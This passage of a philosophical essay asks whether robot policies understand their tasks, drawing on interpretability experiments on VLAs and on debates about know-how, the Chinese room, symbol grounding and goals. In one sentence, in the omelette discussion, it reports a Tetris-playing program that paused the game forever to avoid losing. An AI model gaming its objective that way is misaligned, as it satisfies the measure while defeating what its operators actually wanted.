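A world model could be defined to include facts such as "641 is prime" or "the block belongs in the bowl" as states, alongside the positions. Gupta and Pruthi object that if the states can include anything, no failure of understanding could ever count against the theory, and the explanation comes entirely from whatever someone chose to put into the states. This is a good objection to world models as a general theory of understanding, but it has less force against a claim about one particular network. Experiments can test whether a given robot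 has an internal state that represents where the block should end up, and they could show that it does not.

### Three ways to look inside a network

A linear probe tests whether a network's activations contain specific information. Researchers record the activations $x$ at one layer for many inputs and label each input, for example by whether the block is in the bowl. They then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w\cdot x+b$ is positive when the block is in the bowl and negative when it isn't. If the probe also classifies new inputs correctly, the activations contain the information in a simple form. The probe is separate from the network and doesn't affect the network's behavior.

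Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to find features that nobody has specified in advance. Networks seem to represent more features than they have units, so a single unit helps represent many of them. The autoencoder is a second network, trained to encode the original network's activations using a much larger set of units, only a few of which may be active at once, and to reconstruct the activations from those few. Many of its units each respond to one recognisable thing. Researchers still disagree about how reliably these units match the features that the original network uses.

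Steering means changing a network's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. When researchers fixed that feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

Probes and steering are most informative together. Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board. A non-linear probe could recover the state of each square from the network's activations, with error rates as low as 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probe indicated a different board, the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the new board, even if no real game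 could produce it.

### Looking inside robot policies

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) applied these methods to five VLAs and to ACT, in more than 420,000 runs. In each VLA, a linear probe on the later layers could tell with over 99% accuracy which category of prompt the model had received. Yet when told *not* to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 runs. Information about the prompt was present in the network but made little difference to the robot's movements. The probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the network represents what "not" means, because a probe can distinguish "do" from "do not" by the presence of the word alone. The goal itself was harder to recover from π0.5, with 76.4% accuracy in the part that processes images and language and 62.6% in the "action expert", the part that produces movements.

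In their main experiment, the researchers recorded the action expert's activations during one task. They then replaced its activations with the recorded ones while the robot was in a different scene with a different instruction. π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The effect was much weaker in SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%).

On a real arm, the replay made π0.5 carry out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 when the pair was reversed. Without the replay, the arm never carried out the recorded task in 49 trials. The researchers then moved the object used in the recorded task by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's original position and closed its gripper, whether or not anything was there.

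The replay experiment by Grant and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that these policies learn movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. They overwrote the activations in layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer action expert with activations recorded when the object was still in its old place. Activations that late in the network have presumably almost become movements, so replaying them is not very different from replaying the movement itself. Without the replay, the same policy went to the object's new position.

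Another of their experiments is better evidence that a goal inside the network guides behaviour. In four of the five VLAs, they removed the instruction and edited the activations at its position in the image-and-language part. The robot then selected the right goal, but not after random edits or edits taken from the wrong task. So these networks seem to select a goal in the image-and-language part and work out the movements in the action expert. If so, a robot that reaches for the wrong spot may have selected the right goal but worked out the wrong movements.

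An autoencoder can reproduce most of the variation in a model's activations and still lose information the robot needs to do the task. One autoencoder averaged the activations over the fifty steps of each planned movement. Its reconstruction kept more than 95% of the variation in π0.5's activations, but when the robot ran on the reconstructed activations, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

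Some features may also come from a single recording. *RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which Aiden Swann and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to separate a VLA's reusable motions from its memories of particular episodes, and checked some of these features by steering. A reusable feature for tipping would be active whenever the robot tips something out, while a memorised one would be active only in scenes that closely match one recording. If the dustpan run relied on reusable features, that would be evidence against recall.

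Steering can also change how a robot carries out a task. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found groups of units in OpenVLA associated with words such as "fast" and "slow". In simulation, activating the "fast" units made the gripper move 27.73% further on average than activating the "slow" ones, though the size of the effect varied widely. The link between word and movement is notable because OpenVLA's training never specified what its actions meant. However, speed is part of how a task is done, and the experiment doesn't show that the model represents a goal.

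Lei and colleagues used steering to make robots succeed more often. They recorded up to ten successful and ten failed runs for each task and trained linear classifiers on π0.5's activations to tell the two apart. Then they pushed the activations along the directions the classifiers found. On 15 simulated tasks with changed backgrounds or swapped objects, this raised the average success rate from 44.4% to 66.2% without changing the model's weights. They had picked tasks on which the robot already sometimes succeeded, so the steering probably made existing abilities more reliable.

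They tested the direction of the push on each task rather than assuming that pushing away from "failure" would help, because a pattern that predicts failure does not necessarily cause it.

### Present, used, and used in new situations

These experiments support claims of different strength. A probe can show that information is present in a network, but that is far from enough for understanding, since the camera image also contains the bowl's position without understanding anything. Freeborn likewise argues that probes researchers train afterwards can be evidence of what a network contains, but add nothing to what the system itself can do.

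Steering can show that a network *uses* the information, if changing it changes the behaviour as expected. But a system can use the wrong information, as the driving policy did with the brake light, or use the right information only some of the time. The Othello network seemed to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler rules work well enough when few squares are left.

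To count as understanding a task, a robot must have information about it that it can use in new situations. When the bowl moves or the tool changes, the robot's representation of the goal must stay correct and keep guiding its actions. Otherwise the robot is no different from a small table of stored movements. The robot must be able to use the information this way, but it need not actually move, since a paralysed person can still understand sweeping.

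Unlike the behavioural conception, this one can distinguish between robots that perform equally well. Two robots could succeed in the same ten new scenes, one because it tracks the bowl and the other because it heads for the nearest hollow object. An experimenter who changed the internal representation of the bowl's position would redirect only the first robot, and could then predict that the second will fail when a saucepan is nearer than the bowl.

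Researchers could run the same experiment on the sweeping robot by looking for activations that represent the bowl as the block's destination, shifting them to a spot 20 cm away, and watching how the robot then uses the brush, the banana and the dustpan. If it aimed for the new spot with all three, a single representation of the goal would be guiding it. If it did so only with the brush, it would have one mechanism for sweeping and another for dustpans, and its success with both would look more like the result of training data that happened to cover both. On the representational conception, the robot understood its demonstrations only if one representation of the goal guided it with all three tools, which researchers can't determine from video.

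## Know-how and the grasp of means and ends

People who say that a carpenter understands joints usually mean that she makes good ones, and they can say so without knowing anything about her brain. On this view, skilled performance is itself a form of understanding. A robot might understand sweeping in much the same way, as long as its ability to sweep is really a skill.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished *knowing how* to do something from *knowing that* something is the case. He thought that a stupid player could not become a clever one just by being told a list of truths. He also pointed out that know-how comes in degrees, so a child can partly know how to swim, whereas nobody can partly know a fact such as that Turin is in Italy.

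Ryle's opponents, the intellectualists, hold that know-how is knowledge of facts. The dispute with Ryle matters here because a robot policy outputs movements, not statements of belief. If the intellectualists are right, a robot has know-how only if it knows some facts.

### The regress argument

Ryle's best-known argument against intellectualism is that it would make action impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives a version that comes to four premises:

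1. Anyone who performs an action uses her knowledge of how to perform it.
2. Knowing how to perform an action consists in knowing some fact. (This is intellectualism.)
3. To use her knowledge of a fact, a person has to contemplate that fact.
4. Contemplating a fact is an action.

Together the premises imply that a person who wants to sweep must first contemplate a fact about sweeping. To do that, she must know how to contemplate it, which consists in knowing another fact that she must also contemplate. This regress has no end, so she could never start sweeping. Since people do sweep, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the second.

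Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that the first premise holds only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but someone who trips on the stairs doesn't. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without intending to contemplate it, so the chain stops there. The third premise is doubtful too, since people leave a room by turning the knob without thinking about how doors work.

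This reply works against the version above, but the regress has a stronger form. Löwenstein, in *Why Know-how and Propositional Knowledge Are Mutually Irreducible*, drops the claim about contemplation and starts from the observation that people can apply their knowledge well or badly. A chess player may know all the right maxims and use the wrong one. If applying a fact well takes know-how, and know-how is knowledge of another fact, then she has to apply that fact well too, and so on. Stanley answered that facts come to mind automatically, and that an automatic process is neither intelligent nor stupid. Löwenstein points out that people often read street signs automatically, and reading is still a skill.

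He also uses a dilemma from the philosopher Ellen Fridland. If knowing how to sweep is knowing a general fact, such as that blocks move when pushed from behind, something still has to work out what this means for a block that is half under a napkin. If it is knowing thousands of particular facts, one for each position of the block, something has to pick the right one. π0.5 had the same trouble with altered instructions, often picking the wrong movement even though it could perform each familiar one well enough.

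Fridland and Löwenstein conclude that whatever does the picking must be intelligent, which seems too strong. A robot makes every choice by multiplying and adding numbers, and no single multiplication is intelligent. Ryle's account of people must also end in parts that aren't intelligent, presumably neurons. The regress shows that a list of facts can't guide action without something that applies them, but not that the part that applies them must have know-how of its own.

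### What intellectualism requires of a robot

*The Metaphysics of Malfunction* says that, on Stanley and Williamson's analysis, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is a way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride, and she knows this "under a practical mode of presentation".

The second part is meant to handle cases like this one. A swimming teacher points at someone in the pool and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." This is true, and the beginner believes it, but she would still sink. Intellectualists say she knows the right fact in the wrong way, from having it pointed out to her. Critics object that a "practical" way of knowing a fact is obscure, or is just know-how under another name.

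Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify the idea by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into steps that the machine can already carry out and specifies how to combine them. On this proposal, someone who represents swimming practically represents it as a series of instructions she can follow, while the beginner in the pool can't follow hers yet.

By that standard, a robot could know how to do a task without being able to put it into words. The system in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, which writes a short program to explain a demonstration and passes it to a planner, has something quite close to a practical representation of its task. GEN-1.5 has no such readable program. But other philosophers have argued that human motor skill also depends on representations that involve no concepts, and some intellectualists have accepted this. If such representations can count as practical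 knowledge in people, it is hard to see why a network's could not.

An intellectualist could still deny that GEN-1.5 has any know-how. Stanley and Williamson accept that people and animals can do many things without knowing how to do them, such as digesting food, and perhaps the robot's sweeping is like that. Ryle didn't think that know-how requires knowledge of facts, so he couldn't object that the robot has no beliefs. But he also didn't think that doing something successfully was enough for know-how.

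### Meeting a standard and applying it

A good clock meets the standard of keeping time but does not apply it. Ryle thought that know-how requires both: "To be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them". Löwenstein builds his definition on this remark. For Löwenstein, know-how is the ability to perform well in an activity *in virtue of* understanding what the activity demands. A robot that knows how to sweep, in this sense, gets the block into the bowl because it has some grasp that the block has to go there.

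Löwenstein argues that understanding a standard requires at least a little knowledge of what it takes to meet it, for instance that a sweep is no good if the block goes over the edge of the table. He denies that a learner applies a standard just because it corrects itself when it falls short. The digestive system also corrects many of its own shortcomings, but digesting food isn't something people know how to do. He calls such corrections a "blind regulatory mechanism".

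So although Löwenstein rejects intellectualism, he requires some knowledge of facts as well. His argument is rather thin, consisting mostly of the digestion example and the claim that no other account of understanding could work. The toddlers in Meltzoff's experiment pulled harder when their hands slipped off the dumbbell. They seemed to grasp that it was supposed to come apart, but it isn't obvious that they knew a *fact* about what successful pulling requires. If they did, they knew it without being able to state it, so a robot with a usable internal representation of the block's destination might know a fact too.

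Digestion seems to have no way to change its standard. One could test whether a robot does by demonstrating two tasks with the same objects, sweeping blocks into a bowl and sweeping them off the table into a crate. In both cases a block then falls over the edge. A robot that had only learned that people pick up what they drop would retrieve the block both times. A robot that retrieved the block only when it belonged in the bowl would be making corrections that depend on the task it had been shown. Passing this test once would prove little, since a thermostat also corrects towards whatever temperature someone sets. But a thermostat can't learn a new kind of standard from a demonstration.

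Schmitz makes the distinction differently in *Practical Knowledge*, arguing that practical knowledge is knowledge of ends and means and differs from knowledge of facts in its "direction of fit". When a belief doesn't match the world, the belief has to change, but when the world doesn't match a plan, the person with the plan tries to change the world. Schmitz is writing about recipes, rules and instructions, not bodily skill, but the contrast raises a problem for behaviour cloning.

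During training, a cloned policy's output works as a forecast of the demonstrator's actions, and training adjusts the policy to match them. In use, the same output drives the motors, and the arm moves to match it. So when the robot goes after a block that has slipped away, it may be trying to get the block into the bowl, or it may be carrying out its forecast that a person would go after the block. In the second case, the correction serves a goal that belonged to the people in the recordings. The crate test would help distinguish these cases only if the robot's forecasts did not depend on what those people were trying to do, but a good forecast would depend on this.

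### Four marks of applying a standard

Hasselberger and Lott (2023), in *Where lies the grail?*, say that people acting intelligently know what they are doing, choose suitable means, have some idea of how it is going, and can say why they are doing it. They argue that someone with no sense of how an action is going isn't really in control of it. The table restates these abilities as behaviour that an experimenter could look for without asking the robot anything.

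| Mark | What the sweeping robot would do | What robots have done |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a failure | Change its behaviour when the block misses the bowl | The robot that Liu and colleagues tested usually lifted its arm even when it had grasped nothing |
| Correcting it | Sweep again, from a better angle | Generalist shows GEN-1.5 using its free hand to remove a Lego brick stuck to its fingertips |
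| Stopping when done | Leave a block that is already in the bowl | GEN-1.5 sometimes went on to sort blocks by colour |
| Stopping when the task is impossible | Give up on a block that someone has glued down | In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a gripper closed on the empty spot where its target used to be |

Robots do best at correcting errors, though the evidence for GEN-1.5 consists of selected runs. They have more trouble noticing errors, and many researchers now add a separate system to detect them. *VLA-Corrector* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains a "verifier" that receives the camera images and the robot's joint positions and recent movements. The verifier estimates how far the task has progressed and how likely it is to go wrong, and it prompts the VLA to recover without changing the VLA's weights. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) also adds recovery to a VLA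 whose weights stay fixed. *Echo* (2026) takes a more unified approach, in which the model produces a task-status signal along with its actions.

A robot with a separate verifier can arguably still apply the standard itself, since the verifier and the VLA run in one machine, and people probably also use somewhat different parts of the brain to move and to check their movements. The source of the standard is a more serious problem. Song and colleagues divide a task into stages such as approach, alignment, grasp, transport and placement. Sweeping would need different stages, because the robot never grasps the block, and researchers would have to supply them unless the robot could work them out from the demonstration.

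Stopping is harder to learn from demonstrations than correcting. A recording normally ends because a person switched it off, so it contains little or nothing about what to do once the block is in the bowl. Since people select successful recordings, a cloned policy's training data will rarely include anyone giving up. GEN-1.5's long recordings of ordinary work may be better for learning to stop, because people at work finish tasks and sometimes abandon them.

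Even a clear test of giving up would need careful interpretation. A robot that keeps pushing at a glued block may not detect that it is failing, or it may be trying as hard as Meltzoff's toddlers did. One that stops after exactly thirty seconds may just be following a timer. A robot would provide better evidence if it pushed harder, tried another side, and then stopped sooner when it met a second glued block.

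### Is the brush there to move the block?

A learner could apply the standard for sweeping and still not grasp why the brush goes behind the block. Philosophers call grasping such a reason *understanding why*, and the British philosopher Alison Hills analyses it as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can also infer the conclusion from the reason, find the reason for a given conclusion, and do both in similar cases she hasn't met before.

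| Ability | Applied to the brush | Needs words? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an explanation | Sweep differently after hearing "get right behind it or it will spin" | Yes |
| Give an explanation | Say that the brush is there to push the block | Yes |
| Infer the conclusion from the reason | When the block has to go right, put the brush on its left | No |
| Find the reason for the conclusion | When a person puts the brush to the left of the block and gets stuck, help by moving the block right | No |
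| Do both in new cases | Push with a banana, but not with a feather | No |

The banana and the dustpan are evidence for part of the last row. If the robot had treated the brush as just part of the scene, it would have had no reason to use the banana in its place. But as Generalist describes these runs, people presented the robot with each tool, so it didn't have to *choose* one. To test that, an experimenter could offer it a normal brush and one without bristles, or a sound dustpan and one with a hole bigger than the block. The experimenter could also see what the robot does with the brush when the block is already in the bowl, since a brush meant for moving the block would have no further use.

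Hills's account also raises the question of what the robot gained from its demonstrations. Emily Sullivan objected that knowing a fact takes abilities too, so abilities can't distinguish understanding from knowledge. Morita (2024) answers that a person knows a fact by using abilities she already has, but gains new ones when she comes to understand why it is true. By this reasoning, if the pretrained GEN-1.5 could already scoop a block into a bowl without demonstrations of sweeping, the five minutes of brushing gave it no new understanding of what dustpans are for.

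Being able to act on the relation between brush and block is different from being able to state it, and either ability can occur without the other. A language model can explain what brushes are for about as well as anyone without being able to sweep. GEN-1.5 outputs only movements, so it can't show the abilities in the first two rows. Chimpanzees and one-year-olds couldn't show them either. Not all philosophers think understanding has to be expressible in words. *The Object of Moral Understanding* (2024) discusses a view that explains moral understanding in terms of grasping explanations, and notes that this view doesn't require people to be able to put those explanations into words.

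The same paper describes a gap that matters more for robots. A person can understand why something is so without understanding how it bears on what to do. The paper is about right and wrong, but a physics program would have the same gap if it could explain perfectly why a brush made a block slide but never used that explanation to move a block. GEN-1.5 seems to have the opposite profile. It can use a tool to get a result, but nobody has tested whether it could watch someone else sweep and work out what the brush was for.

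### Does understanding have to earn praise?

Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, accepts that skill can be understanding and argues that current AI can't have it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To have pragmatic understanding of something is to have the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for one's goals, and to be responsible, in the sense of deserving praise, for having gained them.
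2. Being responsible requires awareness of the consequences of one's actions and control over those actions.
3. Current and near-future AI systems have neither.
4. So they have no pragmatic understanding.

The requirement that understanding deserve praise is meant to exclude mere abilities. Most people can see what is in front of them without having earned it, and someone with sharper eyesight doesn't understand more. A radiologist who can see a tumour in an X-ray has learned to do so through deliberate effort, and Stuart counts that as understanding.

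The example works, but effort may not be what makes the difference. If a pill gave someone all of a radiologist's skill overnight, including the sense of which shadows matter and what they would look like in a different patient, she would deserve no praise, but it would be odd to say that she didn't understand X-rays. She could connect what she saw with what it meant, which sharp eyesight alone doesn't let someone do.

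Some tasks, like recognising a stop sign, are so easy that people understand them without notable effort. Stuart allows that this may be a "deviant" kind of pragmatic understanding which earns no praise. Sweeping a block into a bowl must be about as easy, so his exception covers it too. He still insists that such cases require skill, which for him means something a person has learned and can use intentionally. For a task this small, the argument therefore depends on whether the robot acts intentionally, and no longer on whether it deserves praise.

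On that point Stuart follows what he takes to be the majority view in the philosophy of AI, without claiming to have proved it, and gives two reasons. The first is that algorithms are rules, and rules aren't agents. But the question is whether a robot running an algorithm understands, and the robot isn't a rule, just as a person isn't a rule even if rules describe how her neurons behave. The second reason is that an AI system handles symbols with no connection to real objects. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which he says isn't aware of what a protein is. This objection is weaker against a robot whose inputs come from a camera pointed at the block and whose outputs push it. That removes one reason for being sure the robot isn't aware of anything, though it doesn't show that it is.

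Stuart worries that without responsibility the account would apply to too many things, since telescopes and calculators also have abilities far beyond ours. But the four marks exclude both without reference to praise, because a calculator with a faulty key will go on giving wrong answers and a telescope pointed at the wrong star won't look for the right one.

### Making an omelette while the house burns

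Hasselberger and Lott distinguish two ways of acting intelligently. *Efficient task-completion* means performing well at a narrowly defined task, considered in isolation. *Intelligent engagement in an activity* also requires judging when, where, how and why to do it, given the situation and the other things one might do. They imagine a cook who makes an excellent omelette but refuses to leave the kitchen while the house burns down. Similarly, the game-playing program AlphaZero would keep playing brilliant moves while its servers caught fire.

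They argue that human intelligence is of the second kind. It requires a sense of which things matter more than others, which in its developed form is practical wisdom. They explicitly take no position on whether machines could have this. Their distinction therefore supports the claim that if a robot only completes tasks, it lacks the kind of intelligence that people show when they do the same tasks.

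The burning house doesn't justify the further claim that such a robot doesn't understand the *task*. The cook is a fool, but he knows how to make omelettes and what they are for. If he taught a pupil his recipe, we wouldn't warn her that he didn't understand how to make omelettes.

Another of their cooks, a more troubling case, makes one omelette after another and sets them aside, with no idea why anyone would want one. His omelettes are as good as a café's, but he doesn't fully understand what an omelette is, and he might see nothing wrong with serving one frozen. Hasselberger and Lott give a real example of such a failure, a program that learned to play the video game Tetris and paused the game forever to avoid losing. A sweeping robot would fail in a similar way if it got the block inside the bowl by turning the bowl upside down over it, which wouldn't satisfy anyone who wanted the block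 there.

How much a robot needs to know about a task's purpose depends on how much the task leaves open. Hasselberger and Lott contrast narrow tasks, such as locking a door, with broad ones, such as hosting a good party, which involve deciding what counts as success. "Put this block in this bowl" is close to locking a door. The robot needs to know that the bowl should stay the right way up, but it hardly needs practical wisdom. "Tidy the table" is more like hosting a party. A robot that sorts the blocks by colour when asked to tidy may have made a sensible guess about what tidy means, but if it was asked only to move one block, the sorting is just something extra.

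If know-how is a form of understanding, the sweeping robot has shown a modest amount of it, since it used unfamiliar tools as means to the same end and can correct some of its mistakes. It would have a much better claim to understanding if it also chose the right tool itself and stopped when there was nothing left to sweep.

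## Meaning, stakes and consciousness

Some philosophers think the sweeping robot could pick the right tool, correct its mistakes and stop once the block was in the bowl, and still understand nothing, whatever its inner structure. They disagree about whether it would lack meaning, a stake in the outcome or conscious experience.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that meaning would be missing is about language. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English and a stock of Chinese characters, which he can't read. When people pass him more characters, he looks up their shapes in the rule book and passes out the characters it prescribes. He doesn't know that the incoming characters are questions about a story, or that he is answering them as well as a native speaker would. He is doing what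 a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

His target is "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the argument in roughly this form:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
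2. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle added a more general argument that running a program is not enough for having a mind. Programs are purely formal, meaning they operate on symbols according to their shape. Minds have contents, since thoughts are *about* things such as hamburgers. Manipulating symbols by their shape is not enough to give them content, and the room is meant to support this step.

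Block's look-up table seems unintelligent because its mechanism is so crude, but Searle's argument is meant to apply however sophisticated the rule book is. If he is right, finding a neat representation of the bowl inside a robot's network wouldn't show that the robot understands anything.

Many critics accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese but think that the whole system of man, rule book and notes might. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. The philosopher David Cole replies that the answers wouldn't be Searle's. If someone asked Searle in Chinese how tall he was or what he had eaten for breakfast, the program would produce the reply without drawing on his memories or beliefs. Cole's point makes Searle's own ignorance weak evidence that nothing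 in the room understands Chinese, though it doesn't establish that anything does.

### Adding a camera and arms

A natural objection is that the room has no contact with hamburgers, whereas a computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs could see and handle things. Searle replies that this objection already gives up strong AI, because it makes understanding depend on something besides the program. He also thinks the camera and limbs add no understanding. If he sat inside the robot's head, some of the symbols he received would come from the camera and some of those he sent out would drive the motors, but he wouldn't know this.

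For the sweeping robot, Searle would receive long lists of numbers, multiply and add them as instructed, and send out other numbers. Those numbers would make an arm lift a block on a dustpan and tip it into a bowl, but he would not know that the block or the arm existed.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that running a program isn't enough for understanding, but thought that Searle had only described the wrong kind of connection to the world. A man reading symbols inside a robot's head may be a bad link between the robot and a bowl, and better links may exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a case in which the robot rampages through Tokyo while Searle, inside it, follows his instructions. Nobody would blame Searle, because he isn't the one acting. If Searle and the robot are separate in this way, then his not knowing what a dustpan is isn't much evidence about whether the robot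 knows.

Searle admits that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide enough range, it would be rational to think it had a mind, until we learned that a program explained its behaviour. He thinks something made of different materials from a brain could also understand if it had the brain's relevant causal powers, but he doesn't specify what these are, which makes his position hard to apply. Learning that neurons explain human behaviour doesn't stop us thinking that people understand, even though no single neuron understands anything.

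### Learning from contact with the world

Searle wrote about programs with hand-written rules, such as one that answered questions about restaurants, whereas nobody wrote the rules that GEN-1.5 follows. The man in Searle's room could still work through a trained network's arithmetic without understanding it, but training changes where the symbols get their meaning. In a hand-written program, a symbol stands for bowls because a programmer decided it would, and someone else could read it as standing for hats. In a trained network, part of the activity tracks bowls because recordings of bowls shaped it, whatever anyone calls it.

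In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asks how symbols could have a meaning that doesn't depend on someone interpreting them. He compares a pure symbol system to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more characters, never to the things they refer to, such as a horse.

Harnad's solution builds meaning up from the senses. A system first forms "iconic" representations, internal copies of the patterns objects produce on its sensors. These allow it to judge how alike two horses look. It then learns "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that distinguish horses from everything it might confuse them with. Harnad suggests that neural networks could do this learning. The word "horse" becomes a name for whatever the categorical representation picks out. New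 symbols can get their meaning from old ones. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra on first seeing one. In the same way, a robot that had learned to recognise bowls and handles could find its first saucepan from the description "a bowl with a handle".

Harnad's test for such a system is whether it can tell apart, handle, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. A machine that did all this as well as people do would pass what he calls the Total Turing Test. GEN-1.5 finds bowls, handles blocks and accepts instructions, but it produces no descriptions. So its states are probably better grounded than the symbols in Searle's room, although they fall well short of Harnad's full standard. Harnad also warns that even passing the test wouldn't guarantee that the machine's symbols meant anything *to it*.

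### Having something to lose

Even if some of the robot's internal activity really is about the bowl, it may not matter to the robot whether the block gets there. In 1979 the American philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was discussing stories, such as one about a man who betrays a friend. To follow that story, a reader has to know what guilt and self-respect are, and Haugeland thought that only a being that cares about who it is could know that. His objection is separate from Searle's, and he later criticised Searle's answer about memorising the rules.

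Enactivism, a school of thought associated with Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo, traces caring back to life. A living thing is always breaking down and has to keep rebuilding itself from materials around it, so some things are good for it and others bad. Sugar, for example, matters only to something that needs it, such as a bacterium. When a bacterium swims towards sugar, it is responding to what the sugar means for its survival, which enactivists call *sense-making*. A robot, by contrast, doesn't die when its battery runs flat. It stops, and works as before once someone charges it.

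Applied to the sweeping robot, these ideas suggest the following argument:

1. Understanding a task involves grasping that some outcomes are successes and others failures.
2. An outcome can be a success or failure for an agent only if something matters to that agent.
3. Things matter only to beings that have to keep themselves going.
4. The robot isn't such a being.

It would follow that the robot understood nothing about its task, and that no success with the dustpan could change this.

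A person can understand a task without caring about its particular goal. A woman hired to sweep blocks into bowls for eight hours a day might not care where the blocks end up and might spend most of the day thinking about dinner. She still plainly understands the job, since she sweeps again when a block misses and could train her replacement. Some of the people in Generalist's recordings may have been much like her.

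A defender of the argument can reply that the person sweeping cares about other things, such as her wages, but her wages explain why she sweeps, not how she can tell that a block on the floor is a miss. If she won the lottery and stopped caring about her pay, she would understand sweeping just as well as before. An enactivist might add that her body is still keeping itself alive, but it's hard to see what this adds to her grasp of where the block belongs. The bacterium keeps itself alive too, and it couldn't learn anything from a demonstration of sweeping.

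The third premise also raises the question of what would happen if a robot had needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a proposal by the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke that a robot with layers of bodily regulation might have a basis for emotion and meaning. A robot that had to sweep blocks to earn its electricity would have something like the worker's reason to sweep, but its grasp of how to use the dustpan might not change.

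Stakes seem more important for understanding why anyone wants a task done. The worker would stop if she found somebody's breakfast in the bowl, partly because she knows what it's like to have a meal spoiled. A robot could perhaps learn the same rule from examples, but it would have to rely on other people's reactions, while she can draw on her own experience. Haugeland's claim is therefore more convincing when applied to stories about guilt or to a spoiled breakfast than to tasks involving blocks.

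### Goals as useful predictions

Some philosophers think that having a goal requires much less. Daniel Dennett argued that we can predict a thing's behaviour from its physics, from its design, or from what it ought to do given its beliefs and goals. He called the last approach the *intentional stance*. Someone playing against a chess computer can't calculate what its circuits will do, but can predict that it will protect its queen. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail this way really has beliefs and goals, and that there is no further fact about whether it has them.

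Dennett's intentional stance is justified only where assuming a goal helps us predict behavior. Saying that a lectern stays where it is because it wants to tells us nothing new. With a robot, assuming a goal can lead to wrong predictions, as when π0.5 reached for whatever now stood in its target's old place. A person could predict that mistake better from how π0.5 had learned. If the sweeping robot goes after the block whatever tool it has and wherever the block slides, then on Dennett's view it wants the block in the bowl. Generalist's few videos can't show how reliably the robot does this.

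A common complaint is that this counts too many things as having goals. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and Searle replied that any theory with this result is false. Dennett accepted that thermostats have something like very simple beliefs, and thought they differ from us in degree. A robot run by a look-up table would also count as having goals, as long as its behaviour was just as predictable. Anyone who agrees with Block that the mechanism matters will therefore want more than prediction.

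### Goals fixed by history

According to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping blood kept the ancestors of today's animals alive. Hearts also make a noise, but that isn't why we have them. A function needn't succeed often. Most sperm never reach an egg, though that is what they are for. A theory of this kind, called teleological (from the Greek word for "end" or "purpose"), can explain a mistake as a thing's failure to do what its history made it for, whereas a theory based on prediction has trouble explaining mistakes.

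Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether training could give a language model's internal states a real connection to the world. They think a state is about something if it carries information about it and selection or learning has given the state that function. On this view, rich sensory data is not enough. They imagine a "sensorigraph", an implant that records everything a person senses and every movement they make. A network trained on millions of these recordings could continue any of them convincingly. It would connect the sight of a cup with the feel of reaching for one, but it would have learned only to predict recordings.

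This imaginary network is much like GEN-1.5, which learned mainly by predicting what people with recording equipment did next. GEN-1.5's immediate function was to predict their movements. For language models, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this kind of function from an "ultimate" one, such as saying true things. They argue that a model can acquire an ultimate function when people rate its answers and further training rewards the true ones, because success then depends on how the world is. The equivalent for a robot would be training that rewarded it when the block landed in the bowl.

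Behaviour cloning doesn't do this directly, as its loss only compares movements. But people moved the brush as they did because it got blocks into bowls, and they presumably threw out the recordings of failed attempts. The robot's internal states could therefore be for predicting hand movements or for getting a block into a bowl. A training history, like a set of demonstrations, can fit more than one goal. The same difficulty arises with frogs, which snap at flies and also at small dark pellets. Their ancestors survived because the small dark things they caught were usually flies, and philosophers still disagree about whether a frog's visual system is for detecting flies, food or small dark things.

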